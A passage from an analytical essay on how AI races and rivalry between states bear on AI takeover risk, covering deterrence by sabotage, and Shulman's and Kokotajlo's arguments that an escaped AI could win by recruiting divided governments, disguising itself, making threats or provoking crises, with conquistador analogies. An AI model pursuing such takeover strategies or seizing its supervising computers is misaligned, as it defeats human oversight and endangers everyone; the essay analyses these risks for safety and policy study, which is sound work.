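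Those numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. If Amodei is right that researchers learn most from very capable models, a year with an almost dangerous system might be more useful than several years with weaker ones, and the race would have helped on balance. But if safety also depends on new laws, trained inspectors and international agreements, the lost eighteen months could matter more. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

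It is also unclear whether a losing rival would negotiate, as Aschenbrenner expected it would. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The Chinese response to Amodei's essay supports this. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang accused Amodei of asking for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Bauschard worries that a very large lead would convince China it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort while it still could.

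### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that the threat of disruption could hold everyone back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. A state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI.
2. Its rivals expect to suffer whatever happens. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them.
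3. The rivals therefore sabotage the project, with anything from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres.
4. Every state foresees this, so none makes the bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that this already describes the present situation. To keep it stable, they want states to tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside those data centres. If the scheme worked, it would give every country more time for safety research without requiring much trust, and the openness would add some scrutiny. Katzke and Futerman also expect sabotage, but they treat it as a reason not to start a race at all.

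A small calculation shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Say that a successful bid is worth *V* to the state that makes it, a failed one costs *L*, and rivals manage to stop a bid with probability *q*. The bid is worth making as long as (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *qL*, so deterrence works only if

*q* > *V*/(*V* + *L*)

To deter a project, rivals need a better than even chance of stopping it if the prize is as large as the loss, and a more than 90% chance if the prize is nine times as large. A government that believes superintelligence would let it rule the world is therefore very hard to deter, though under the theory the same belief should make its rivals willing to attack.

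Rivals would also need to know when to attack. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in a RAND collection called *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), observes that satellites can't track AI progress the way they count missiles, because much of it lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't inspect. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is more hopeful about tracking chips and large data centres, but he accepts that knowing where the hardware is doesn't reveal who controls it or what it is computing. A state could know where its rival's data centres are and still not notice when a better algorithm, running on the same machines, began an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list surveilling rival projects and setting thresholds for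 escalation among the problems with no purely technical solution.

Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much. Algorithms are harder to destroy than buildings, and Aschenbrenner thought that someone could explain the key ones for an advanced system in a one-hour call. Copies of the weights could also survive elsewhere. A saboteur would delay the project and then have to attack again, and a country with nine times its rival's computing power could absorb many more such losses. The threat of sabotage would probably restrain China more than the United States.

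Targets can also defend themselves. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller's chapter on averting attacks on AI projects includes hardening and concealing facilities among the options. Concealment would have the usual upstream effect of secrecy, which is to reduce outside scrutiny of safety.

The danger of escalation comes partly from uncertainty about who did what. According to the collection's editors, Mueller argues that a large physical strike would be obvious, but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay covert, which makes them difficult to deter by threatening retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to deter bids for dominance, but it only delays a developer that mistakes it for an engineering fault. A developer might also mistake an engineering fault for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

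A dispute about nuclear weapons underlies this. Aschenbrenner expected that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that no state could rely on this, because it could never rehearse the attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power can fall behind in AI without risking its survival, and has much less reason to race or to sabotage. But Mueller and Brundage both worry that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike was technically impossible.

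The threat of sabotage seems more likely to discourage an openly announced national crash programme than steady progress at commercial laboratories, which may never give rivals a clear moment to intervene.

### Whether speed could reduce the danger

Kreps argues nearly the opposite, that going faster might be safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. This uncertainty worsens the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to others, and they respond in kind. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

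She proposes shortening the period and making progress more visible through published test results, information about computing power and hardware audits. She also expects AGI to help, because governments could use it to predict how a rival would react to a blockade or how sanctions would affect their own economies. If rivals shared some of these forecasts, they would misread each other less often.

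In his chapter, Brundage reaches the opposite conclusion about speed. Besides the familiar worry about cutting corners, he argues that fast progress leaves governments too little time to handle the consequences. One of his examples is a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market flash crash, in which automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before any human understands it. He also says competition makes crises more likely, including loss of control over an advanced AI. The hotlines and doctrines that helped stabilise the Cold War took years to develop, whereas AI could change the strategic situation in weeks.

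The editors suggest the answer depends partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely. It probably does. Kreps acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret, and that China might prefer secrecy. Her argument depends on the race being both fast and open, but a faster race gives each side more to gain by hiding its methods.

There is also less to gain from hurrying through the ambiguous period if it will be short anyway. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period to shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, which is much closer to Brundage's forecast.

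Kreps is mainly concerned with war. She considers AI that makes factual errors and governments that trust it too much, but the AGI in her argument is a well-designed forecasting tool without goals of its own. Her proposals would help with misalignment indirectly if they prevented a war that would have put AI research under military command. They could also help directly by giving outsiders more information about what developers were building. But governments could pursue this openness at any speed of development, and faster development leaves less time to find flaws.

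### Security, state attention and independent projects

Fear of a rival gives governments and companies a strong reason to protect advanced models from theft. Preventing theft would reduce the number of groups able to run a dangerous system, including groups that would remove its safeguards. Some of the same protections should make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself out of its developer's network. Brundage thinks even enemies may want each other's AI to be secure, just as the United States and China would each generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be well secured.

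Rivalry gives AI companies a motive to improve their security but leaves them little time to do it. Brundage cites an estimate that the companies need years to fix their weak defences against states, yet they expected to have extremely capable systems within months or years. Parrack lists time to improve those defences as one benefit of slowing down.

Tighter security also tends to keep out independent researchers. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. This might partly solve the problem, but rivalry doesn't produce such access by itself, and frightened security officials might well oppose it.

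Governments that see AI as a matter of national survival will pay closer attention to the companies building it. They can require tests and help with security in ways that no company can arrange alone, and they can deal directly with rival governments. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is an encouraging example of rivals cooperating before a catastrophe, since nuclear hotlines, as Brundage notes, came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

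But state attention makes development more careful only if officials fear the AI as well as the rival. Brundage expects that armed forces will not tolerate being much more cautious than their competitors. A defence ministry with that attitude might check a new system closely for flaws that would make it less useful in war, but show little interest in flaws that would appear only if the system became powerful enough to disobey.

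Competition could also help by producing several independent projects that can learn from each other's mistakes. Amodei treats the attacks by OpenAI's agents as a warning to the whole industry, and says similar but less severe incidents have occurred at Anthropic. He also describes a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be more responsible. When new employees choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Rivalry could plausibly increase care this way, although it works best for practices that recruits and customers can see.

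Several projects also mean several chances to fail. If each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Competition over safety would have to cut each project's risk to about 2% for the five together to be no riskier than a single project with a 10% risk. The combined risk would be lower if the projects used similar methods and so tended to succeed or fail together, but then they would also be more likely to overlook the same flaw.

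## The view that human divisions help an AI during a takeover attempt

Suppose one of those five projects builds a dangerous system that escapes its developers' control. It may plan, program and negotiate better than anyone alive, but it starts out owning nothing. Humans own the computers it runs on, the power stations that supply them and nearly all the weapons. The AI could steal what it needs, or it could find people willing to provide it. Most of those who think conflict raises P(S given B), the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, think a divided humanity would contain more such people.

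Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, made this case most fully in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He described two ways a takeover might go. In the first, AIs secretly gain control of the computers that are supposed to supervise them, then wait while humans, perhaps hurried by an arms race, build the robots and factories the AIs need. In the second, AIs move early because they expect newer AIs to replace them or because someone might catch them while they wait. AIs that move early control few machines, so they depend much more on human help.

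### Offers to countries that are behind

In Shulman's example, the United States and its allies lead in AI. An escaped AI approaches governments on bad terms with them, such as North Korea's, Russia's or China's. It asks for workers and for server farms under its control, and in return offers technology that would let the country catch up. Shulman thinks this technology might be worth as much as the planet, so the AI could be generous. The two sides wouldn't need to trust each other much at first, because the AI could begin with gifts whose value the government could check immediately.

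The AI might also be able to make threats. Shulman argues that if it could build weapons of mass destruction, governments would have to treat it roughly like a nuclear power. The country that had lost control of the AI would then hesitate to bomb the country now hosting it.

Refusing the offer protects a country only if everyone else refuses too, and this is where rivalry comes in. Say that a government values a world in which nobody takes the deal at *v*, and a world in which it refuses but another country accepts at 0. It values accepting at *a*, which is low because the AI may well break its promises. If *q* is the chance that another country will accept, the government does better by accepting when

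*a* > (1 − *q*)*v*

If *a* is 0.2, a government that is happy with the world as it is (*v* = 1) accepts only if it is more than 80% sure that another country will. A government that expects its rivals to dominate it anyway (*v* = 0.5) accepts if it is more than 60% sure. So distrust makes acceptance more likely by raising *q*, and resentment does so by lowering *v*. The AI also needs only one government to accept. If 20 governments each had an independent 5% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept would be 64%.

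### Whether any government would agree

Patel found this hard to believe. He wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and he hoped that even Russia and China would turn down the Faustian bargain. Earlier he had suggested that a government might rather see most of its people die than lose all its power to an AI.

Shulman replied, "One might hope that," but he thought the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never elected the officials who claimed authority over it, that it wasn't intrinsically hostile to humans, and that it could treat its partners well with little sacrifice. It could add that if this government refused, another might accept. The AI would argue more skillfully than the best human negotiators, and through hacking it would have learned a great deal about the people it was talking to. It might also threaten leaders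 personally. Shulman thought governments choosing between mass death and surrender would be weighing certain death now against promises that might turn out to be true.

Patel's objection works best against an AI that is open about what it is and what it wants. He recognized this limitation and suggested that the AI could pretend to be a criminal gang looking to rent servers. The AI might also pose as a disloyal employee of an American laboratory, and a government already trying to steal AI secrets could mistake the approach for a success by its own spies. Patel also recalled that Lyndon Johnson spent decades convincing segregationists that he was their ally, took their help, and did the opposite of what they wanted once he was president.

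It is unclear how likely such a deal is. The governments that would gain the most are often the most suspicious. North Korea's rulers have stayed in power partly by preventing anyone else from building an independent power base inside the country, and an AI with its own server farms would have one. A government could also accept the AI's first gifts and then cut off electricity to its servers.

But one small host might be enough. Shulman noted that in the invasions of Iraq, American forces inflicted roughly a hundred times the losses they suffered, largely because their weapons were accurate. He expects AI to improve sensors, targeting and piloting much further. An AI that could do this for its allies would need fewer of them, and it might soon make them too dangerous to attack. He was more cautious about propaganda. When Patel imagined superhuman chatbots wrecking a country's morale, Shulman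 answered that none of these tools is a magic weapon and that people resist persuasion.

### Warnings, distractions and provoked wars

Hostility between countries could help an AI even if every government refused to deal with it. A country that loses control of an AI will want to warn others, but its rivals may suspect a trick. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival has lost control of an AI, and that the rival would issue a warning 90% of the time if it had. If a rival still in control of its AI would issue a false warning only 1% of the time, a warning raises the probability to about 48%. If it would do so 20% of the time, a warning raises the probability to only about 4%, and few governments would shut down their own data centres over a 4% chance.

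Critics in both countries dismissed Amodei's slowdown proposal as a ploy, which makes the second case easy to imagine. An actual emergency would produce more evidence than an essay offers, but a government might hesitate to share the best of it, such as logs of what the AI had broken into, because that would also expose weaknesses in its own networks. It might even say nothing, to avoid admitting to an enemy that it had lost control of the AI.

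A government in a war or a serious crisis also has less attention for a misaligned AI. Its cyber specialists are busy with the enemy, and it may depend too heavily on the suspect system to turn it off. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI emergencies, describes a scenario in which an AI causes a disaster to distract the government. The disaster looks like terrorism or a natural event, and the disruption makes the government less able to detect and respond to the AI.

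They also suggest that an AI might begin by instigating a war between great powers, or might work with terrorists or hostile states to make one more likely. They call their scenarios illustrative and consider the particular story they tell quite unlikely. They don't explain how the AI would start the war or why it would be better off afterwards.

A war between great powers might well leave a misaligned AI worse off, because it would put at risk the data centres and chip factories that the AI needed. Shulman thinks the threat of mutual destruction may deter a misaligned AI less than it deters a state. Developers routinely create and delete copies of an AI during training, so its goals may not depend on the survival of any one copy. But the AI would still need enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy after the war. Shulman calls this the main limit on the idea, because with current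 technology the equipment would have to be very large. Until an AI had solved that problem, a long and tense crisis would probably suit it better than a nuclear exchange.

An AI could provoke such a crisis much more easily between states that already expected the worst of each other. On this view, states would need relations good enough to ask each other about a suspicious incident and believe the answer, because peace without that trust would give little protection.

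### Three conquests with local help

Most of this is speculation about a situation nobody has seen. Shulman used the Spanish conquest of Mexico to show that small groups of outsiders can exploit divisions. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already developed the comparison in detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), adding Francisco Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean.

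| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572, when Spanish control was complete | 1506–1513 |
| European force | About 500 on landing, about 1,000 at the final assault | 168 at the start | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | An empire of several million, with a capital of over 200,000 | An empire much bigger than the Aztecs' | Richer and more populous states, some with more cannons |
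| Local help | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final assault | Inca generals and puppet emperors | Allies won by exploiting local conflicts |
| Disease and civil war | Smallpox and an uprising during the war | Both, before he arrived | Neither |

Cortés's campaign depended heavily on allies. He fought some of the peoples he met on the way to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and recruited others who resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and governed the city through him. After a revolt in 1520, he and his men fought their way out with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. The following year he came back with the army shown in the table. Kokotajlo put the native share of Cortés's forces at 98%, and the numbers for the final assault give a slightly higher share.

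In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo used these cases to argue against a picture of takeover he thought simplistic. In that picture, an AI starts in a laboratory with almost no resources, so it can win only if god-like technology makes it stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors had no such technology. Their guns took two minutes to reload, they fought mostly with swords, and many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

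He proposed a different model, in which conquest is a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey:

1. The newcomer offers itself as a Schelling point, meaning an obvious choice that people can rally around without first agreeing among themselves.
2. It defeats one rival, which it can do while it is still small.
3. The victory brings in allies, sometimes including the defeated rival.
4. It uses those allies against the next rival, and some rivals join without a fight.

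A force of 500 that tripled with each victory would number more than 120,000 after five victories, so its original size hardly matters if it wins its first few battles. In the discussion after the talk, someone asked why no empire had covered the whole world if each conquest made the next easier. Kokotajlo answered that communication gets harder with distance, and that groups hold together less well once their enemies are weak and far away. Another participant estimated that premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. An AI that could copy itself and communicate instantly might not face the same limits.

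Kokotajlo imagined a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them. The first group wins, but the advisers become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to suppress the rest. The AI would have to be about as cunning relative to its opponents as the conquistadors were relative to theirs.

### What the historians add

Kokotajlo described himself as a non-historian working from encyclopedia articles, though he later read several books and stood by his conclusions. Historians strongly support him on the importance of local allies. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo writes that the Spanish invasion would have been impossible without them. Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* goes further.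 The Publishers Weekly review of the book concludes that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives.

Cortés saw early that he could exploit local divisions. Nancy Fitch (2004) reproduces a passage from his second letter to the Spanish king, in which local people warn him against Moctezuma's vassals. "I was not a little pleased on seeing their want of harmony," he wrote. He thanked each side privately for its advice and let each believe that he trusted it more than the other. His approach is a close human analogy for an AI that negotiates with two rival governments at once.

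But Cortés was writing to impress the king, and his account may exaggerate how much control he had. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, a review of a later book by Restall, Cañizares-Esguerra explains that every history since that letter had assumed Cortés led the conquest, and that Restall challenges this assumption. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) adds that Restall's conquistadors were free agents, not royal soldiers, and that many of them were Indigenous or Black African. This counts against Kokotajlo's explanation that technology and superior strategic and diplomatic skill together won the war. Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades and had its own reasons to fight, so it may have been using Cortés at least as much as he was using it.

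That reading makes the precedent more worrying in one way, because an AI wouldn't need to fool allies who were eager to use it for their own purposes. Carballo also explains why the allies misjudged the outcome. Mesoamerican empires usually dominated and taxed their subjects but left local politics and religion alone, and the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect Spain to rule differently. A government that made a deal with an AI might similarly assume that the AI would behave like a powerful foreign state, since those are the only powerful allies the government has known.

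In return for their help, the Tlaxcalans negotiated a degree of self-government that lasted through the rest of the sixteenth century, and they fought beside the Spanish in later conquests. Kokotajlo omits this from his summary, in which the Spanish betray their allies and break the treaties. An AI might also keep some of its promises for a while, which would make its offers more attractive to the next government it approached.

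*Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia in the Sixteenth Century* (Scammell, 1980) makes a stronger case than Kokotajlo does for the importance of allies to Albuquerque. Portugal had about 1.5 million people, while Asia had many millions. Scammell argues that the Portuguese succeeded very largely by exploiting local conflicts and securing local help, and rejects explanations based on European morale, diet or technology. At Goa, Albuquerque pressed mercenaries, war elephants, dancing girls and musicians into service.

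### Disease, infighting and luck

Matthew Barnett, whose criticism Kokotajlo acknowledges in his essay, thinks the American cases mainly show the effects of disease. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war, and over time it and other diseases killed most of the population. Barnett argues that a society that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command also collapses.

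Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% loss would only cut the odds against the Spanish from 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one. He added that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that Albuquerque won without help from disease. Barnett didn't think Albuquerque's case was strong evidence, because Albuquerque mostly took ports and successful military campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo pointed out that one of those ports, Malacca, was a city-state with a much larger army than Albuquerque's. For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of "chaos & disruption", but he removed the limit after reading more history.

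If Barnett is right, human conflict could matter more than Kokotajlo's final version implies. A small force that can conquer only a society in disarray has to find or create one, and wars and civil wars are common causes of disarray. However, a society that has lost most of its people is an extreme case. The United States and China can be bitter rivals while both their governments work well, and the conquests in the Americas are weak evidence about how much that milder division would help an AI.

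It is harder to explain why the conquerors' own divisions didn't stop them. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and during it he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. He then recruited the survivors. Pizarro's men fought a civil war against each other, and rivals at home got Albuquerque demoted. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Europeans off against each other, and answers that the Europeans were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". He infers that AIs could take over the world while competing fiercely among themselves.

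This doesn't explain much, because it doesn't specify which ways matter. The conquistadors shared a language, a religion and a king, and they all stood to lose if the local people drove the Europeans out. Copies of one AI might have at least that much in common, but AIs from rival companies might not, in which case a government could try to win over one of them against the others. Shulman acknowledges that AI factions that were bad at cooperating could end up in destructive fights, as human states can.

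Luck may also have played a part. Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions wandered around the Americas and starved, and said the same nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. He gives these failures little weight because the Americas had no other large empires to attack. But Cortés also nearly lost everything in battle several times. An AI that had to win a series of risky fights might fail at any of them, and unlike Cortés, it could also lose everything if someone found and disconnected its computers in time.

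### Plassey and Japan

One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay proposed the Battle of Plassey as another example. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company, with about 3,000 men, faced the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000. Clive had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, who kept a large part of the army out of the fighting. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler, deposed him three years later, and by 1765 had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. No epidemic had weakened Bengal. Clive also exploited a division within a single government, which good relations between states wouldn't have repaired. A president who feared losing office, or a general planning a coup, might be easier for an AI to recruit than a whole country.

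Japan is the most useful counterexample. Western powers with far better weapons forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, yet it kept its independence and became a great power itself. Another comment on the essay credits this to there being no gap in diplomatic skill between Japan and the West, and wrongly adds that Japan avoided a change of regime. Opponents of the shogun, Japan's military ruler, overthrew him in 1868 and fought a civil war to secure the new Meiji government. French officers had trained the shogun's troops, and a British merchant had sold guns to his enemies. Japan therefore had the kind of split that Cortés exploited.

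Neither side in Japan's civil war let its foreign supporters take over. Both knew what Britain had done to China in the Opium Wars. The foreign powers were also wary of each other and declared neutrality when the fighting began. The war was short, and the winners bought foreign technology and hired foreign experts without giving foreigners control. People who understand the danger can therefore fight each other and still refuse outside help on terms that would ruin them both. Governments today have at least heard of AI takeover, which puts them closer to the Japanese than to the Tlaxcalans, although an AI might be much better than a British gun merchant at hiding its goals.

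### How division could get in an AI's way

The conquests also suggest that unity can be dangerous. Cortés and Pizarro each captured an emperor and gave orders through him, which worked because so many people were used to obeying one man. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no central ruler to capture, and they kept their independence from Spain for more than two centuries. A world with one government, one military network and one family of AI systems might be as vulnerable as the Inca Empire was.

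Rival states avoid some of this risk without meaning to. They keep separate networks and armed forces, and they forbid each other's equipment in sensitive places. Their spies watch foreign data centres and might notice strange activity that the owner had missed or wanted to hide. The sabotage plans that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could also be used to destroy an escaped AI's computers. Countries also train their own AIs, and one country's AIs might detect what another's were doing. This last protection would fail in the scenario at the start of Shulman's interview, in which all the AIs want a takeover and wait until they can act together.

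Whether separation helps overall depends on how much of the world an AI must control to win. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of taking over any one network of computers and weapons. The table compares a united world with one network to a divided world with three, assuming the three attempts are independent.

| What the AI needs in the divided world | Chance in the united world | Chance in the divided world |
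|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three networks | 30% | 66% |
| Any two | 30% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3% |

Shulman's account of deals with lagging states belongs in the first row. If a single host country can shelter an AI until nobody dares to attack it, each additional independent country gives the AI another chance to find a host. The lower rows apply if the remaining countries can notice what has happened and destroy the AI's base while it is still weak. To do so, they must act quickly and trust the country that raises the alarm enough to believe it.

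The three networks wouldn't really be independent either. Rivals use many of the same programs and steal each other's AI models, so a flaw in one network may well exist in the others. Forces on high alert can respond quickly to an AI, but they can also attack each other over a false alarm.

Most of the protection in the lower rows comes from keeping the systems separate, and countries can do that without being enemies. France and Britain are allies, and each has its own nuclear weapons and chain of command. The two governments would probably also believe each other's warnings. But hostility gives states a motive to keep their systems separate that friendly states may lack, since sharing a network is cheaper. If the United States and China ever settled their differences, they would have to choose to keep paying for separate systems.

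## The view that human divisions do not matter against a far stronger AI

People who think human conflict is irrelevant to a takeover attempt have a far stronger AI in mind. Keeping three networks separate, for example, helps only if an AI would struggle to take over all three. An AI with a 99% chance of taking over each network would have a 97% chance of taking over all of them, and it would hardly matter how well their owners got along.

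### The claim in its holders' words

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, stated this view most explicitly. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he argued that an attack by AIs "could succeed against the combined forces of the entire world". He used "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Karnofsky described two ways this could happen. In the first, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI with what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers improves itself, hacks software across the world, manipulates people and designs weapons that can overpower armies. The second could happen with AIs no cleverer than people, if there were enough of them. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, and estimated that the computers used to train it could then run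 several hundred million copies for a year. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more computers.

He also considered the hope that rival companies and governments, each with its own AIs, would keep one another in check. He thought this balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs shared goals that conflicted with ours and were willing to coordinate, because only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans would matter. His version of the claim therefore assumes that the AIs are united, but not that any one of them is brilliant.

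Yudkowsky and Soares assume a much more capable AI. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped). In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that "once a rogue superintelligence exists as an opponent, humanity has essentially already lost". They don't expect such an AI to make a clumsy mistake that lets someone shut it down at the last second.

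Both passages imply that a united humanity would fare little better than a divided one, though neither makes the comparison. Cooperation during a fight can't do much for a side that lost as soon as the fight began.

Some of this certainty comes from how they define superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another supplement, defines artificial superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Under that definition, P(S given B) is close to 1 for any superintelligence that tries, whatever the state of human politics. But the first dangerous system needs only a real chance of success. An AI with a 30% chance would be extremely dangerous without being a superintelligence in the treaty's sense, and we can't tell from the definition whether human divisions would help it.

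Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would come to decide our future, much as people now have more say than many kinds of animal do over what becomes of those animals (Oxford Martin School, 2014). If that superintelligence were unfriendly, he wrote, "our fate would be sealed" (quoted in Productivity Readers' summary of his book *Superintelligence*). Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants would probably give whoever had it a decisive advantage over every other actor in the world.

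Nobody can say exactly how humanity would lose. In his interview with Shulman, Patel suggested that Yudkowsky would compare this to chess. You can be sure that an advanced program will beat you without knowing which moves it will play, and if you did know, you would be as good as the program. Shulman didn't think this was enough, because if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch a few ways it could happen.

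Chess also shows that pooling human effort can help a lot against a stronger player but would help hardly at all against a far stronger one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played an internet team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move with advice from young experts. He was a better player than anyone on the team and he won, but it took 62 moves, and he had to work far harder than he would have against almost any one member alone. A modern chess program would beat the same team easily.

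### What they say about races and treaties

The same writers care a great deal about rivalry before a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that no one can win the race. He and Soares repeat the claim in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, reasoning that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". But they also say that humanity can stop, and that stopping might not even be very hard.

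*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* calls AI development "a race to suicide" and argues that a government that understood this would not want to win. In its view, people who expect cheating are imagining leaders who believe AI has a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It concedes that some state might be reckless enough to take those odds. On this view, the race comes mostly from a mistake about the danger and would end if governments corrected that mistake.

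Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on every government being persuaded. They think that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made it clear that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't make the attempt. They would accept limited military action against a state that went ahead anyway, and even war if that state chose to escalate. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

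This would take extraordinary cooperation. Their draft treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. It also requires countries to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities that international inspectors can monitor. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on the executive council of the agency in charge.

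In a more recent proposal, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would form a coalition with a shared technical body that would update the limits as AI advanced. The proposal focuses on hardware because software is hard to monitor. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Countries too divided to agree on anything could not carry out either scheme.

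Yudkowsky and Soares allow that unity might help after a near miss. They imagine a world that has joined in a sincere, closely monitored effort to solve alignment, where an AI turns out to be smarter than its engineers thought and nearly escapes. People in that world might learn from this and be more careful. Yudkowsky and Soares call this scenario a fantasy, and they don't recommend that governments attempt a joint project. In the actual world, they expect a company that had such a scare to retrain its model and carry on, or to argue that the solution was a more advanced AI.

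Bostrom, too, put his hopes in what people do beforehand. Humans' one advantage over the animals in his analogy is that "we get to make the first move". In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he said that if humanity were sane and "had our act together globally", it would postpone building superintelligence until it knew how to do so safely. His pessimism, like that of the 2025 book, is about a humanity already facing a hostile superintelligence. In both views, human cooperation could prevent that situation.

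### How strong the AI has to be

A simple formula shows when the claim follows. It is an illustration, of a kind that economists use to model contests, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let *a* be the AI's strength, *h* humanity's strength and *u* the share of that strength that humans manage to use together. The chance that the AI wins is

*p* = *a*² / (*a*² + (*uh*)²)

If *h* is 1, *a* = 0.5 means an AI half as strong as all of humanity. A fully united humanity has *u* = 1. Suppose a divided one has only *u* = 0.3.

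| AI's strength *a* | AI's chance against a united humanity | AI's chance against a divided humanity | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 74% | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 92% | 42 |
| 3 | 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

Division matters most at an intermediate value of *a*, the square root of *u* (here about 0.55), where the gap is (1 − *u*)/(1 + *u*), or 54 percentage points. By the last row, the claim that division does not matter is very nearly true.

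This view is never exactly true, because division raises the AI's odds of winning at every level of strength. Those odds are *a*²/*u*², so cutting *u* from 1 to 0.3 multiplies them by 11. That changes the result a lot if the contest was fairly even and very little if the AI was almost certain to win anyway. In the last row, humanity's chance of survival falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,100. Someone who valued even a slim chance might think that matters, although a loss of less than one percentage point is tiny next to the uncertainty about everything else.

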